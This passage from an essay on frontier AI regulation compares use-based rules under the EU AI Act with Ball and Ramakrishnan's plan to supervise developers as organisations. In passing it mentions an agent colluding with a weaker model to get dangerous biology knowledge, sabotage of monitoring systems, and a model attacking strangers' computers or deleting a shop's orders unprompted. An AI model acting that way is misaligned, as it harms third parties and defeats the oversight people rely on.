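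The two parts have also taken effect at different times. The first bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties on general-purpose models since August 2025. Most of the high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which the National Law Review reported entered into force on 27 July 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The amending law also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. So in December 2026 the Act, though designed around uses, requires more of the developer of a frontier model than of an employer who uses that model to reject applicants.

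### Regulating the developer as an organisation

Ball and Ramakrishnan would attach the rules to the company. Ball is a policy analyst who joined the White House science office before their paper appeared, and Ramakrishnan is a law professor. Their sample wording covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. The rules would apply to the company's risky activities as a whole.

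One argument for supervising AI companies compares them with banks. Regulators approve medicines one at a time, because a drug takes years to develop and does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. They supervise the bank behind a financial product, because a safe product can become risky overnight if the bank fails. AI systems also change quickly, and their safety depends on what the company is doing.

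Part of the argument is that compute thresholds go out of date. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that reasoned before it answered. It beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but its training almost certainly used too little compute for SB 1047 to have covered it. Compute is also hard to count. A regulator would have to decide, for example, whether to include failed training runs or the compute used to produce synthetic training data.

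A law could avoid these problems by naming the dangerous abilities themselves. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers would then have a reason not to look for those abilities, a drawback that behaviour triggers share. If developers had to report regularly, whatever they found, that incentive would be weaker, and regulators would not have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one.

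Some dangers do not come from any single model. A spy might steal the method for training a powerful model, or a dishonest employee might sabotage the systems that monitor one. A capable agent that knows nothing about dangerous biology could work with a weaker model that does. The attack on Hugging Face depended partly on how OpenAI had set up its test and responded to earlier alarms, and a supervisor of the company could have examined both.

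The proposal's main weakness is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies and individuals who spend far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this and say they have no very good answer. They recommend investing heavily in stronger defences for critical infrastructure, which Kapoor and Narayanan also want. A company might also split its spending between subsidiaries to stay under the threshold, but banking and labour law already have ways to deal with that, and there are so few frontier developers that the split would be obvious. Unlike California's revenue threshold, a spending threshold would cover a company that spent billions before it had anything to sell.

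Choosing whom to regulate also leaves open what they must do. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach could support anything from regular disclosure to the constant inspections that nuclear plants face. ARI, an American advocacy group, complains in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no existing law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. An article in Lawfare describes how a self-regulatory organisation, like those in American finance, could set such standards. All frontier developers would have to obey its rules, and a government agency would supervise it. The White House is reportedly considering the idea, though critics fear that the industry would control such a body.

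### Facts, costs and responsibility

According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the main frameworks for frontier AI largely agree on what developers should do, such as assessing and reducing risks and publishing a safety plan. They differ more over what to govern.

Part of that disagreement is about facts. One question is how quickly published models match the best ones. Kapoor and Narayanan believe it takes months, in which case restricting a release gains little more than time to prepare. It would gain much more if matching them took years. Another question is whether AI's hacking skill helps defenders more than attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automatic tools for finding software flaws have outperformed people for years and became part of ordinary defence. But they accept that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk, and that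 restricting access might help for a while. Evidence could settle these questions, perhaps with different answers for hacking and biology.

Each side also thinks the other's rules would be more burdensome. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators were seriously considering until March 2025. It would have required larger businesses to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI used in decisions that could materially affect people's access to jobs, loans and other services. The bill defined such decisions so broadly that advertising a job on social media might have counted, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that governments would need ever stricter licences to keep powerful models away from people who would misuse them. They also worry about officials acting outside the normal lawmaking process. ARI (2026)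 claims that the Trump administration already regularly blocks releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria.

These comparisons often set a good version of one approach against a bad version of the other. If ten developers each spent $20 million on compliance, the total would be $200 million. If 100,000 businesses each spent $5,000, the total would be $500 million, though each business would notice it less. A full comparison would also include the value of delayed products and the harm that each rule prevented, which are much harder to estimate.

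Evidence cannot settle who should bear the burden. Kapoor and Narayanan think restricting people who did not cause the harm requires a stronger justification. The British MP Damian Collins took the opposite view in a 2023 parliamentary debate, saying that companies should have to show that their systems are safe. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree with him, since they think developers who profit from AI have a moral duty to bear some of the costs of its misuse.

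Their principle also applies most naturally to misuse, where there is a criminal to blame. When a model attacks a stranger's computers without being told to, there may be no guilty user, and only the developer could have trained it differently. If the shop's agent deletes every order because somebody gave it a password it did not need, preventing the loss would have been easiest for the shop.
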